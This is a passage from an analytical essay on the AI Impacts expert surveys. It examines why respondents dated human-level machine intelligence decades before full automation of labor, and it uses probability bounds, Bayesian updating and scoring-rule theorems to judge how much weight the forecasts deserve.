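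Opinions about timing are harder to pin down. Only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought a great deal about when HLMI would be developed. If Alexander is right that many people form their answer when someone asks, many respondents had no earlier opinion for the survey to measure. Even if they did have one, the survey produced two incompatible dates for it, and the typical researcher could hardly believe both.

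The survey can still correct researchers' impressions of each other. AI Impacts asked 671 of them how much they thought they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would exist. Only 10% said "a lot", and 44% said "not much". Yet individual forecasts ranged from the next few years to hundreds of years from now. Many researchers apparently think their field is closer to agreement than it is, and we can learn this without trusting any of the dates.

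Treating ESPAI purely as a poll means giving up the inference from "researchers expect HLMI by 2047" to "HLMI is likely by about 2047". That inference assumes that researchers' opinions on timing are a decent guide to the truth, which the critics deny. Even the first statement is true only of how researchers answer a question about tasks, so anyone reporting it as the field's view of when machines will outperform people should also give the 2116 answer about occupations.

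## Whether the two questions ask about the same event

The contradiction between the HLMI and FAOL dates disappears if respondents thought the two questions were about different things. Both dates could then be sensible, and the mistake would be in comparing them. In *Some survey results!*, a blog post about the first round, Grace (2017) wrote that full automation of labor is "logically required to be before HLMI", but respondents may not have thought so.

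In the preprint on the 2023 round, Grace and colleagues draw on their experience of testing the questions to suggest two ways people may have misread them. When asked about occupations, respondents may have estimated when machines would be adopted, or they may have counted physical work as part of occupations but not of tasks. In the version published in 2025, Grace and colleagues omit both suggestions and say only that participants may see the two milestones as less closely connected. They give no reason for the change, so it isn't evidence against either suggestion.

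### Other dates that come after HLMI

HLMI requires machines to beat people at every task, so no single job or task should have a later forecast date than HLMI. Three did in the 2023 survey: the jobs of surgeon and AI researcher, and the task of solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics. These anomalies help test the explanations below.

The mathematics task gives an AI a list of famous unsolved problems, such as the Millennium Prize problems, and requires it to solve one without further help. Respondents put a 50% chance of this 27 years away, three years after HLMI. This does not prove that any individual was inconsistent, for three reasons:

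- Mostly different people gave the two dates. Each respondent dated four tasks drawn at random from 39, so only about 176 of the 1,714 people who dated HLMI also dated this task. The rest may never have thought of it.
- The difference may be chance. Only about 250 people dated the task, so the standard error of their average probability could be as high as three percentage points or so. Three years on the HLMI curve correspond to about five points.
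- HLMI means outperforming human workers, who may be unable to solve these problems either. This loophole is narrow, though, because the AI needs to solve only one problem on the list, and a person has already solved one of the seven Millennium problems.

Events have since followed the order the definitions imply. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved a Millennium problem by October 2026, but machines still cannot do every task better and more cheaply than people.

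The date for AI researcher is harder to explain. Only the FAOL respondents dated jobs, so this date also came from a different group, but it is later than the dates for HLMI, the mathematics task and surgeon, and the median probability for 2043 was only 10%. McCluskey noticed the same anomaly in the 2016 results.

### Feasibility or adoption

"Full automation of labor" sounds like an economy without workers, and a respondent who skimmed the instruction to ignore adoption could easily have estimated a date for that instead. *AI Impacts Survey December 2023 Edition*, a commentary on the results, raises the related possibility that respondents expect people to bar machines from at least one job, which would be enough to prevent full automation.

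This explanation correctly places adoption after feasibility, but the length of the gap is a problem. For 69 years, employers would have to keep hiring people for work that machines could do better and more cheaply. The commentary calls it bizarre to expect humanity to "effectively sit on that for several generations".

The FAOL respondents' other answers don't fit well either. Using the same definition of "fully automatable", they expected machines to be able to do a truck driver's job in about 12 years and a retail salesperson's a little sooner. Replacing every truck driver would take a long time after the technology worked, so they were probably thinking of feasibility when they gave those answers. The words "full automation of labor" in the last question could have changed what they had in mind, but they had already given a late date for AI researcher.

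Respondents also named an occupation that they expected to be among the last to become automatable. Grace and colleagues sorted the answers into standard occupational categories, and the most common were computing and mathematics (91 answers), science (77), healthcare (56), management (49), and arts, sports and media (39). With the possible exception of management, these look like jobs that respondents consider difficult, rather than jobs that law or custom reserves for people. If respondents had been thinking about adoption, we would expect many of them to name jobs of the second kind, such as priest or judge.

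Adoption therefore probably explains some answers but not most of the gap. If it did, the HLMI date would keep whatever weight it had as a forecast of what machines can do, and the FAOL date would be a forecast about employers and lawmakers. Even then, some doubt would remain because people who missed an instruction in the FAOL question may also have missed the words "every" or "more cheaply" in the HLMI question.

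### Mental tasks and physical jobs

A machine would need something like hands to take over a plumber's job. If respondents thought of tasks as things a computer does and of occupations as including manual work, 2047 would be their date for software and 2116 their date for robots. Each date would then be informative about one of these, and the usual mistake would be to read 2047 as the date for both.

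If this explanation is right, manual jobs should have late dates. Surgeon fits, but truck driver does not, and AI researcher, a job people can do almost entirely at a desk, has a later date than surgeon. The jobs that respondents expected to be among the last to be automated also came mostly from computing and science.

The HLMI respondents had some reason to think of physical work too. Four of the 39 tasks are plainly physical: folding laundry, assembling LEGO, wiring a house, and running a five-kilometre race in a robot body. If AI Impacts chose each person's four tasks at random, with every task equally likely, about 36% of respondents dated at least one of these. The group as a whole expected AI to be able to wire a house, the latest of the four, in 17 years, well before HLMI.

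Another set of answers makes a long delay for robotics unlikely. AI Impacts asked some respondents how likely it was that global technological progress would speed up dramatically once HLMI existed. The median answer was 20% within two years of HLMI and 80% within thirty. Someone who thinks such a speed-up is likely would hardly expect robotics to take another 69 years.

### Narrow tasks and whole jobs

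A commenter on *AI Impacts Survey December 2023 Edition* suggested that respondents read "task" as "bounded, self-contained task". Machines could then do every task but not the parts of a job that nobody would call a task. The commenter pointed out that the survey doesn't seem to explain how to interpret the word.

This explanation fits the date for AI researcher well. One of the 39 tasks was to carry out a machine learning study and write a paper that a leading conference could accept, and respondents expected this in 19 years. But the task starts from a one-sentence description of the research question. A researcher also has to find the question, notice when a project is failing and supervise students, and people who know the job may think these are the hard parts.

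Grace made a similar point about the 2016 results. If the survey had included the occupation "math researcher", respondents should have given it a later date than the narrow task that the paper calls "math research", because the occupation involves more. This explains why a job can come later than one of its tasks, but not why all jobs should come later than all tasks, unless respondents also thought that the rest of a job does not consist of tasks. Labour economists usually treat an occupation as a collection of tasks, but computer scientists may well use the word "task" more narrowly.

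The follow-up questions about a world with HLMI give a rough idea of how much this could explain. AI Impacts asked how likely AI was to become vastly better than humans at all professions after HLMI. The median answer was 10% within two years of HLMI and 60% within thirty.

The first figure supports the narrow reading. The commentary argues that 10% makes no sense, because machines able to do everything better than people would be vastly better from the start. The figure makes more sense if respondents thought HLMI left out much of what professionals do. The word "vastly" may also have lowered the answers, since a machine can be slightly better than a person.

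The second figure suggests that the narrow reading cannot explain the whole gap. If HLMI arrives in 2047, a 60% chance within thirty years means AI is more likely than not to be vastly better at all professions by 2077. That milestone is harder to meet than FAOL, yet 2077 is 39 years before the FAOL date. The comparison is crude because it combines one group's median answer with the average forecast of others. Still, respondents who had HLMI in mind did not seem to think AI would need another 69 years before it could automate the professions.

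This explanation fits the evidence best among those based on a different reading of the questions. If it is right, respondents did not contradict themselves, but their HLMI date is for a weaker milestone than the definition describes. The date would then be poor evidence about when machines will be able to do everything that people do.

### The assumption that science continues

Only the HLMI respondents had to assume that scientific activity would continue without major negative disruption. The FAOL respondents could allow for wars, pandemics or a long halt to AI research, which would make their dates later even if both groups had the same event in mind.

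One can work out how likely they would have had to think a disruption was. Let *D* be the probability of a major disruption by year *t*, and suppose that without one FAOL comes no later than HLMI. Then

P(FAOL by *t*) ≥ (1 − *D*) × P(HLMI by *t*, given no disruption),

because the right-hand side counts only the futures without a disruption. Rearranging gives

*D* ≥ 1 − P(FAOL by *t*) / P(HLMI by *t*, given no disruption).

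In 2023 the average forecast for 2037 was 10% for FAOL and at least 25% for HLMI. *D* would have to be at least 60%, so a typical respondent would have had to expect a major disruption to science within 14 years.

The 2016 answers are more extreme. Grace reports that, among respondents who were given a number of years, the median probability of HLMI within 20 years was 10%, while the median for the automation of all occupations was 0.01%. A disruption would need a probability of 99.9% to explain this thousandfold difference. The formula is only approximate for medians, but no reasonable correction would lower the figure to one that researchers might believe.

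It also seems unlikely that many FAOL respondents thought about disruption, since their question didn't mention it. The missing assumption is therefore at most a minor cause of the gap. The HLMI date does depend on that assumption, however, so anyone who thinks a major disruption is fairly likely should expect HLMI somewhat later than the survey date, even if they trust the respondents completely.

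### The questions that came first

Before the main question, FAOL respondents estimated when several occupations would become automatable, ending with one they expected to be among the last. Grace explains that the 2016 survey asked the HLMI question without these preliminary questions.

The order of the questions could matter because the date for "all occupations" depends on the hardest one. A person who has just named a very hard occupation and dated it can hardly give an earlier date for all of them. Nobody asked the HLMI respondents to think of the hardest task, and they may have pictured typical ones. If they took the survey's own tasks as typical, they were picturing easy ones, since respondents expected AI to be able to do all but six of the 39 within ten years.

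The order of the questions distinguishes the groups less clearly than this suggests, because the FAOL respondents dated narrow tasks too. If all 2,488 people who dated either milestone also dated four tasks, each task would have received about 255 answers, close to the 250 or so that Grace and colleagues report. So the tasks may have influenced both groups, but only one group answered the main question immediately after a list of occupations.

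The date for the Millennium task fits this explanation well, since people who overlooked the hardest tasks would date HLMI too early. The date for AI researcher fits less well, because respondents gave it before they had to name a very late occupation, so searching for a hard case cannot have caused it.

AI researchers' familiarity with their own job may have led them to give a later date for its automation. A reader of Grace's post remarked that "naturally" they had picked their own job as the hardest to replace, and respondents also often named computing and mathematics among the last occupations to be automated. This could be pride, but people also know more about the awkward parts of their own work than about those of a truck driver's work. If they had thought as carefully about their own work when dating HLMI, they might have given a later date for that as well.

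If the preceding questions caused the gap, the two groups were dating the same event and the difference is a framing effect. It would still be unclear which date was more distorted. The questions about occupations may have led people to consider difficulties that the HLMI respondents overlooked, in which case the later date reflects more careful thought. Or a few hard examples may have dominated their thinking and made them too pessimistic.

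### No settled view

Alexander's suggestion that many respondents made up their minds on the spot is compatible with the other explanations. Someone without a settled view has to base an answer on whatever comes to mind, such as the connotations of "task" or the job they have just been thinking about. If so, neither date tells us much about what those respondents believed before the survey.

Some instability must be present whatever people took the words to mean, because the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities wordings gave different dates for HLMI itself.

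Respondents did, though, expect machines to master AI research decades after truck driving, which suggests that they had a reasonably clear idea of which jobs are harder for machines, even if they had little idea of when machines would master them.

Respondents also followed the rules of probability when they could see that a rule applied. The chance that a milestone has arrived cannot fall as time passes, and Grace and colleagues discarded the 555 of 17,793 answers (about 3%) that broke this rule. Nearly everyone kept related answers in order when those answers were next to each other.

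The most likely explanation seems to be that many researchers had only a loose idea of the timing, and that "every task" made respondents think of smaller and easier things than "all occupations" did, especially after several questions about jobs. If so, they were neither dating two clearly different events nor holding two firm, contradictory beliefs about the same one.

### Studies that would decide

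AI Impacts always varied the definition, the assumption about science and the preceding questions together, so comparing the two dates cannot show which difference matters. An experiment could vary them separately. With two versions of each there would be eight questionnaires, and researchers could see, for example, whether people who date four occupations first also give a late date for HLMI. Each explanation implies that a different change should close most of the gap:

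| Explanation | Change that should close most of the gap |
|---|---|
| Adoption | Replace "full automation of labor" with a phrase about what machines could do |
| Physical work | State that tasks include manual ones |
| Narrow tasks | State that doing a whole job counts as a task |
| Disruption | Give both groups the same assumption about science |
| Preceding questions | Ask both groups the same questions first |
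| No settled view | Show each person both questions |

The last change would be the simplest to make. The most useful version would put the two questions far apart and then show respondents both of their answers. Respondents who had meant different things by the two questions could keep both dates and say which occupation would still need a human once machines could do every task. Those who had no settled view would probably change one of the dates, and which one they changed would be informative. *AI Impacts Survey December 2023 Edition* also calls for such clarifying questions. Nobody seems to have published either experiment.

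Another check needs no new survey, because the anonymised 2023 answers are public. AI Impacts assigned the narrow tasks at random, so some people got harder examples than others. About half of the respondents should have dated at least one of the six tasks that respondents collectively expected to take more than ten years. If examples shape what people understand by "every task", this half should give later dates for HLMI. With roughly 857 people in each half, the standard error of the difference in average probability would be at most 2.4 percentage points, so the test could detect a fairly small effect. The test would work only for people who dated the tasks before HLMI, so whoever runs it must first check the order of the questions.

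The same data would show whether individuals contradicted themselves. Everyone who dated HLMI and four tasks provides four pairs of nested milestones, nearly 7,000 pairs in all, and anyone who dated a task later than HLMI violated the ordering. The obvious place to start is with the 176 or so people who dated both HLMI and the Millennium task. If most of them gave the Millennium task the earlier date, the anomaly in the averages comes from comparing different people. In the FAOL group, each person's date for the last occupation could be compared with their date for full automation. The two dates should be about the same, and a large gap between them would support the adoption reading after all.

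A 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues gave people who had also answered in 2016 exactly the same questions again, including the one about HLMI, according to a team member's comment on *2022 AI expert survey results*. Comparing each person's two answers would show how stable these opinions are. If most answers moved by only a few years, people probably already had a view in 2016. If they moved by decades in both directions, news about AI could hardly be the reason, and the idea that people form their answers on the spot would be much more plausible.

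## How much weight a contradiction takes away

Critics and defenders of the surveys mostly agree that the contradiction weakens the surveys as evidence, but they disagree about how much. The answer depends on how many researchers would contradict themselves and how far the dates are likely to be from the truth. The 2023 answers allow a rough estimate of both. The calculations below are illustrations, not published results from AI Impacts or its critics, and they assume that HLMI implies FAOL.

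### How many researchers would contradict themselves

AI Impacts reports that, among people given the fixed-probabilities wording, the median raw answer for a 50% chance of HLMI was 20 years and the 85th percentile was 50 years. For FAOL, the median was 70 years.

Let *Hᵢ* be the number of years respondent *i* would give for HLMI, and *Fᵢ* the number the same respondent would give for FAOL. We see only one of the two for each respondent. A respondent is consistent if *Fᵢ* ≤ *Hᵢ*.

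If every respondent were consistent, the medians would be in the right order, just as the averages would. At least half of the respondents gave an HLMI answer at or below the HLMI median. If each of them had given a FAOL answer no later than their HLMI answer, at least half of all FAOL answers would also be at or below the HLMI median, so the FAOL median could not exceed it. But the FAOL median is 70 and the HLMI median is 20, so some respondents must be inconsistent.

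Out of 100 typical respondents, at least 85 would say 50 years or less for HLMI, and at least 50 would say 70 years or more for FAOL. These add up to 135, so at least 35 people must be in both groups. They would date FAOL at least 20 years after HLMI, which is too large a gap to explain by rounding.

The same reasoning works for any number of years *x*. Respondents who would answer *x* or less for HLMI either would also answer *x* or less for FAOL, or would break the rule. Therefore

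P(*H* ≤ *x*) ≤ P(*F* ≤ *x*) + share who break the rule,

and so

share who break the rule ≥ P(*H* ≤ *x*) − P(*F* ≤ *x*).

At *x* = 50 this gives at least 0.85 − 0.50 = 35%.

Chance could account for only a small part of this. With 875 HLMI respondents and about 390 FAOL respondents in this wording, the standard error of the difference is about 3 percentage points. Because *x* was chosen after looking at the answers, the margin must be wide enough to hold for every *x* at once. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which limits how far a sample is likely to stray from its population, gives a margin of about 12 or 13 points. Subtracting that margin still leaves more than 20% of respondents.

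Other answers give similar minimums:

- For a 10% chance, the 85th percentile for HLMI was 20 years and the median for FAOL was 40, so again at least 35% would break the rule.
- Among people with the fixed-years wording, at least 85% gave HLMI a probability of 4% or more within 20 years, and at least half gave FAOL 2% or less. This also makes 35%.
- The same people gave HLMI an average probability of 54.6% within 40 years and FAOL only 24.7% within 50 years. By the earlier argument about averages, at least about 30% would therefore break the rule. This is despite the ten extra years for FAOL, which Grace and colleagues trace to a mistake in an earlier survey that they kept for continuity.

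The 35% repeats because of which percentiles AI Impacts listed, since 85 minus 50 is always 35, so the repetition isn't a sign of precision. Someone with the full data could try every *x* and would probably find a higher minimum. For a 90% chance, the listed percentiles guarantee hardly anything, because the 85th percentile for HLMI and the median for FAOL are both 100 years. The medians are still in the wrong order, at 50 years for HLMI and 100 for FAOL.

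The calculation depends on the two groups being alike, which random assignment should ensure, and on the questions differing only in whether they ask about tasks or occupations. If the preceding questions or the assumption about science moved the dates apart, at least 35% of people would still give contradictory answers on the two questionnaires, but their views might be consistent. If HLMI only means that FAOL is close, a gap of a year or two would not be a contradiction, but 20 years is too long to count as close.

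### Why the true share is probably much higher

Medical researchers face the same problem. In a drug trial, each patient receives the drug or a placebo, so the results show how each group did but not how many individuals would have done better on the drug than on the placebo. Ruiz and Madrid Padilla (2022), in *High confidence inference on the probability an individual benefits from treatment*, bound that number with a formula that originated with the mathematician Makarov. If we replace the drug with the FAOL question and the placebo with the HLMI question, their lower bound becomes the formula above, evaluated at the *x* that gives the largest difference.

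No analysis of the same answers could raise this minimum without further assumptions. *Bounds on the Distribution of a Sum of Two Random Variables* (2024) proves that one can always pair the two groups' answers so that the share exactly equals the minimum.

To find the upper bound, suppose that everyone kept the same rank in both groups, so that the person at the 15th percentile for HLMI was also at the 15th percentile for FAOL. That person would say 7 years for HLMI and 20 for FAOL, the median person 20 and 70, and the person at the 85th percentile 50 and 200. Everyone would then probably break the rule. The percentiles therefore allow the share of people who break it to be anywhere from 35% to 100%. This is an example of the problem described in *Identifying the Distribution of Treatment Effects under Support Restrictions* (2014), that such bounds are often too wide to be informative.

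But the low end of this range is less plausible than the high end. For the share to be as low as 35%, most of the researchers who expect HLMI within 20 years would have to put FAOL at least 70 years away, while those who expect HLMI in 20 to 50 years would have to put FAOL no later than HLMI. That seems unlikely, because researchers who are more optimistic about tasks are probably also more optimistic about occupations.

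Suppose we fit a bell curve to the logarithms of each group's answers and assume that a person's HLMI answer is unrelated to their FAOL answer. By this rough calculation, the FAOL answer would be later in about 80% of cases. The share would be higher if people who are optimistic about one milestone tend to be optimistic about the other. With a correlation of 0.5, for example, it would be nearly 90%.

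Ruiz and Madrid Padilla warn against confusing a comparison of two randomly chosen people with a comparison of two answers from one person. Strictly, the 80% comes from comparing two randomly chosen people. It estimates how many individuals would contradict themselves only if we add the assumption about how each person's two answers are related. That assumption seems reasonable here, so most respondents, not just a careless minority, would probably give later dates for occupations than for tasks.

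The number of inconsistent respondents gives the critics only limited support, because it doesn't show how far apart each person's dates are. Someone who dates FAOL one year after HLMI counts the same as someone who dates it 180 years after. Even if every respondent were inconsistent, the HLMI median could be close to the truth.

### How large an error the dates share

The calculation compares waiting times as ratios rather than differences, because mistaking 10 years for 20 is a worse error than mistaking 100 for 110. It therefore uses natural logarithms, in which doubling a waiting time always adds 0.69.

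Suppose that HLMI and FAOL are the same event and that *θ* is the logarithm of the true waiting time. The logarithms of the two median answers are then

*y*(HLMI) = *θ* + *b*(HLMI) + sampling error,

*y*(FAOL) = *θ* + *b*(FAOL) + sampling error,

where each *b* is that question's shared error, as in the averaging formula. Suppose also that the two shared errors are independent, that each is as likely to make the date too early as too late, and that both have the same standard deviation *τ*.

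Subtracting one line from the other removes the unknown *θ*. The medians of 20 and 70 years differ by ln 70 − ln 20 = 1.25. The difference between two independent errors has a standard deviation of √2 × *τ*, so the natural estimate is

*τ* ≈ 1.25 / √2 = 0.89.

A typical shared error would therefore multiply or divide the waiting time by e^0.89, or about 2.4. For the HLMI median of 20 years, the range within one standard deviation is about 8 to 49 years.

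Sampling error is much smaller than the shared error, roughly 0.04 for the HLMI median and 0.07 for the FAOL median. The shared error is nearly as large as the spread of individual HLMI answers, whose logarithms have a standard deviation of about 0.95. If the estimate is right, the 875 HLMI answers together are about as informative as one answer from someone with a typical personal error but none of the shared error. This is a much stronger objection to the survey than its response rate or sample size.

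Even if the errors are not independent or equally large, at least one of the two medians must be off by a factor of √3.5 (about 1.9) or more. This is the ratio version of the earlier 34.5-year bound.

AI Impacts mentions that purists might call expert opinion "undefined or unstable" instead of saying that experts disagree. The calculation works under either description because it measures how far the answers are from the date, whether people misjudged the date or had no view until they took the survey.

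### What a planner should then believe

A hypothetical planner in 2023 has not seen the survey. The planner's best guess is 50 years, with a standard deviation of 1.2 in natural logarithms. This *prior*, the planner's belief before seeing the evidence, has a 90% interval of about 7 to 360 years, somewhat wider than the interval of 10 to 300 years that McCluskey held before he thought about the contradiction.

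Bayes' rule tells the planner to average the prior and the survey answers, with weights that depend on how uncertain each one is. A source with standard deviation *s* gets the weight 1/*s*². The prior therefore has the weight 1/1.2² = 0.69, and each survey answer has 1/0.89² = 1.27. (Sampling error is small enough to ignore.)

If the planner learns only the HLMI answer, the new estimate in logarithms is

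(0.69 × ln 50 + 1.27 × ln 20) / (0.69 + 1.27) = 3.32,

which is about 28 years. If the planner learns both answers, it is

(0.69 × ln 50 + 1.27 × ln 20 + 1.27 × ln 70) / (0.69 + 1.27 + 1.27) = 3.68,

which is about 40 years. The alternatives look like this:

| What the planner uses | Median | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No survey | 50 years | 7 to 360 |
| HLMI answer at face value | 20 years | 19 to 21 |
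| HLMI answer, allowing for shared error | 28 years | 9 to 89 |
| FAOL answer, allowing for shared error | 62 years | 19 to 201 |
| Both answers, allowing for shared error | 40 years | 16 to 99 |

Taking the HLMI answer at face value means allowing only for sampling error. That gives an interval of 19 to 21 years, which is so narrow that few people would defend it. Putting the survey's median into a model as a fixed number requires an even stronger assumption, because it ignores sampling error too.

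Ignoring the survey also seems wrong. Even with a shared error this large, the HLMI answer alone lowers the planner's median from 50 years to 28, and the two answers together make the interval much narrower than the prior. Grace's phrase "pretty uninformative" is therefore too harsh if this model is roughly right. However, a planner who knows both answers should expect advanced AI 12 years later than one who has read only the HLMI headline, which removes most of the shift towards an early date.

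The table understates how much weight the contradiction takes away, because every row that allows for shared error already uses the 0.89, which comes from the contradiction. A planner who knew only the HLMI date would not have had that reason to distrust it, and might have assumed a shared error of 0.3, a factor of about 1.35. From the HLMI answer, this planner would have estimated 21 years, with an interval of 13 to 34. Learning of the FAOL answer and raising the shared error to 0.89 would nearly double the estimate, to 40 years, and widen the interval to 16 to 99. McCluskey also became less certain, but his midpoint hardly moved, which makes sense if he had never relied much on the HLMI date.

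The result also depends on the planner's prior. If the prior median is 10 years, with the same spread, updating on the HLMI answer alone moves the median to 16 years, and updating on both answers moves it to 28. A planner with that prior today would have another reason to update less, because the respondents had not seen the past three years of progress.

### What the model gets wrong

A single pair of questions gives a poor estimate of an error. If the errors follow a bell curve, a 90% confidence interval for *τ* runs from 0.45, a factor of 1.6, to about 14, a factor of more than a million. So the pair shows that the shared error is not small, but it sets no useful upper limit. Ten unrelated pairs with a typical disagreement of the same size would narrow the range to factors between 1.9 and 4.1.

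The earlier rounds add no new pair of questions, because the 2016, 2022 and 2023 rounds all used the same two. The published times until a 50% chance imply shared errors by factors of 2.0, 2.5 and 2.6 in those rounds, respectively. If the error comes from the wording, the later rounds only measured it again.

The size of the implied error also depends on the probability chosen. The raw medians for a 10% chance were 5 years for HLMI and 40 for FAOL, which implies a shared error by a factor of 4.4. For a 90% chance, the medians were 50 and 100 years, which implies a factor of only 1.6. In ratio terms, the two groups disagreed most about the early dates, although the gap in years is smaller there. Planners who care mainly about whether advanced AI might come soon should therefore trust the answers less than the factor of 2.4 suggests.

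The two answer formats also give waits for HLMI that differ by a factor of two, which implies that the format alone introduces an error of a factor of 1.6. If this error is independent of the error from whether the question asks about tasks or occupations, the wait estimated from one question in one format is typically off by a factor of nearly 2.8. Averaging over both formats removes some of this error.

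It helps to see which results survive a different shared error:

| Shared error, as a factor | HLMI answer only | Both answers | 90% interval with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 22 years | 38 years | 23 to 63 |
| 2.4 | 28 years | 40 years | 16 to 99 |
| 7.4 | 39 years | 44 years | 10 to 200 |

The median hardly changes when the planner uses both answers, but this is partly luck. The geometric mean of the two survey answers is 37 years, which is close to the prior of 50, so the weight the planner gives them has little effect on the median. The width of the interval depends heavily on the shared error, and so does the estimate of a planner who uses only the HLMI answer.

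#### If one question is sound

Averaging the two answers makes sense if both are noisy estimates of the same date, but not if respondents understood one question and misread the other. Suppose that, after seeing both answers, the planner thinks it equally likely that only the HLMI answer is sound or that only the FAOL answer is, and allows the sound one a shared error of 0.3. The planner should then give even odds to about 21 years and about 69 years.

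The average of 40 years now falls in a range that is unlikely whichever question is sound. The planner should give only about a 12% chance to a wait of 30 to 50 years, whereas the averaging model gives 35%. The averaging model also puts the chance of advanced AI within 20 years at 11%, half the prior's 22%. If one question is sound and the other was misread, that chance is about 21%. Averaging would therefore badly mislead someone planning for early scenarios if the problem was a misreading.

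The FAOL answers give some reason to take this possibility seriously. According to AI Impacts, the probabilities that respondents gave FAOL by 2080 and by 2100 form two large clusters, one near zero and the other near 100%. The HLMI answers do not split like this. A single error that moved everyone's date by the same factor would not by itself produce two clusters. Some respondents may have read the FAOL question much as others read the HLMI question, while the rest had something much harder in mind. But the clusters could also come from ordinary disagreement about AI, since someone fairly confident of a date before 2080 will give a probability near 100%, and someone confident of a much later date will give one near zero.

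#### Errors common to both questions

The calculation cannot detect an error that affects both questions equally, so two dates that agreed perfectly could still be equally wrong. If everyone overestimated both waiting times by half, *y*(HLMI) and *y*(FAOL) would rise by the same amount and their difference would stay at 1.25.

A planner can allow for such an error but has to guess its size. Adding an error shared by both answers, with a standard deviation of 0.5 (a factor of 1.65), leaves the combined estimate at about 41 years but widens the interval from 16–99 years to 14–122. If the planner also has reason to think the error goes in a particular direction, as the forecast for unsolved mathematics problems suggests, the estimate should move too.

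## Whether inconsistent forecasts are also inaccurate

If HLMI implies FAOL, then 2047 and 2116 cannot both be right, so at least one of the forecasts is wrong. Critics often treat the contradiction as a sign that the respondents are poor forecasters in general. A theorem about probabilities supports this view less than it first appears to. The survey's track record is better evidence, because AI Impacts also asked about dozens of narrower tasks, many of which AI can now do.

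### Why some coherent forecast always does better

A set of probabilities is *coherent* if it obeys the rules of probability, whether or not it is accurate. *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (Predd et al., 2007) proves that for every incoherent forecast, some coherent forecast scores better whatever the outcome.

A common scoring method counts an event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't, then squares the difference between this number and the forecast probability. The forecaster's penalty is the sum of these squares over all the events, so lower scores are better. Squaring rewards honesty. Someone who believes that an event has a 60% chance expects a penalty of 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24 if they report 60%, and 0.2425 if they report 65%. Without the squares, exaggerating to 65% would lower the expected penalty from 0.48 to 0.47. A scoring rule is called *proper* if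 forecasters minimize their expected penalty by reporting the probabilities they believe.

The arrival of HLMI by some year implies the arrival of FAOL by the same year. Predd and colleagues use an example in which a forecaster gives 95% to the first of two events related in this way and 55% to the second. They compare this with a coherent forecast of 60% and 90%. The last column below adds another coherent forecast, which gives both events 75%, the average of 95% and 55%.

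| What happens | 95% HLMI, 55% FAOL | 60% HLMI, 90% FAOL | 75% for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both arrive | 0.205 | 0.17 | 0.125 |
| Only FAOL arrives | 1.105 | 0.37 | 0.625 |
| Neither arrives | 1.205 | 1.17 | 1.125 |

The incoherent forecast has the highest penalty in every row. There is no row for HLMI without FAOL, because that cannot happen.

Geometry explains why this always works. Each forecast is a point in a square, with the probability of HLMI on the horizontal axis and the probability of FAOL on the vertical axis. The three possible outcomes are three of the corners, and the coherent forecasts fill the triangle between them. The penalty is the squared distance from the forecast to the corner for the outcome that occurs. An incoherent forecast lies outside the triangle, and moving it to the nearest point of the triangle brings it closer to all three corners. A coherent forecast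 can't be improved this way, because any move takes it farther from at least one corner.

Bruno de Finetti had already studied the case of squared errors. Predd and colleagues extend the result to every continuous proper scoring rule that adds up the scores of separate events, so it doesn't depend on squaring the errors. Pruss (2021), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules*, shows that a condition weaker than continuity is enough.

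### What the theorem leaves open

The guaranteed improvement can be very small. Let *h* be the probability of HLMI by some year and *f* the probability of FAOL, with *h* larger than *f*, and replace both with their average *m*. If neither milestone arrives, the penalty falls from *h*² + *f*² to 2*m*², which is a drop of

(*h* − *f*)² / 2.

The drop is the same if both arrive, and larger if only FAOL does.

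The 2023 survey's forecasts for 2037 put FAOL at 10% and HLMI at at least 25%. Using 25% for HLMI, the guaranteed improvement from repairing the contradiction is 0.15² / 2, or about 0.011. If neither milestone arrives by 2037, the combined penalty for the two answers is 0.0725, and the repair removes about 16% of it. If both arrive, the penalty is 1.3725 and the repair removes less than 1%. Nearly all of the error would then come from having thought both milestones unlikely, which is coherent.

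Coherence also requires no knowledge of the subject. Someone who has never heard of AI could give both milestones a 50% chance of arriving by 2037 and obey every rule of probability. This person's penalty would be 0.5 if both arrive or neither does. The incoherent survey forecast does better if neither arrives and worse if both do. Leaving aside the case in which only FAOL arrives, the survey has the lower expected penalty unless the true chance that both arrive by 2037 is above about one in three. The theorem guarantees only that some coherent forecast beats the survey, which may not be this person's.

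The theorem also doesn't show which of the two dates to prefer. Lowering the HLMI forecast from 25% to match the 10% for FAOL increases the penalty if both milestones arrive, and raising the FAOL forecast to 25% increases it if neither does. Among forecasts that give the two milestones the same probability, only those between about 17% and 19% do better than the original pair in every case. Choosing a shared probability outside that range requires evidence about AI, or about how respondents read the questions.

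### Repairing incoherent forecasts

In several experiments with real forecasts, Daniel Osherson and Moshe Vardi found that making a panel's probabilities coherent also made its members more accurate. Their method, described in *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability* by Predd, Kulkarni and colleagues, collects every probability that the panel gives and finds the coherent set that differs from them least, measured by the sum of squared changes.

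This supports the critics less than it seems to. When the adjustment is exact and accuracy is measured by total squared error on the same events, the theorem guarantees an improvement before anyone collects data, so we learn something new only from the size of the improvement or from success on some other measure of accuracy. The experiments also compare each forecast with a repaired version of itself. They show that removing contradictions helps, but not that people who contradict themselves know less than people who don't.

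Predd and colleagues call human judges "notoriously incoherent" and cite the conjunction fallacy. People, including experts, often rate two claims as more likely to both be true than one of those claims is to be true. The HLMI and FAOL forecasts have the same structure, because HLMI is the more demanding event but received the higher probability. If capable people regularly make this mistake, making it is only weak evidence that someone lacks knowledge of the subject.

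A panel can also be incoherent when none of its members is. Predd and colleagues illustrate this with three imaginary judges who each skip one of three questions:

| Event | Alice | Bob | Chris | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *p* | 75% | 60% | – | 67% |
| *q* | 20% | – | 0% | 10% |
| *p* and *q* | – | 40% | 0% | 20% |

Each judge's answers are coherent, but the panel's average probability for "*p* and *q*" is twice its average for *q* alone. This happened because Bob gave a high probability for "*p* and *q*" but skipped *q*. ESPAI's respondents skipped questions too, but that doesn't explain their contradiction, because random assignment made the two groups alike, whereas three judges may differ by chance. The example still shows that findings from experiments on incoherent individuals may not apply to ESPAI, whose visible contradiction is between groups.

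Applying Osherson and Vardi's method to the 2037 figures would give both milestones a probability of about 20%. This is closer to the HLMI answer, and above the range of 17% to 19%, only because the HLMI question counts for more, with more than twice as many respondents. But most of the error seems to be shared, so the extra respondents should add very little weight.

### Removing incoherent forecasts

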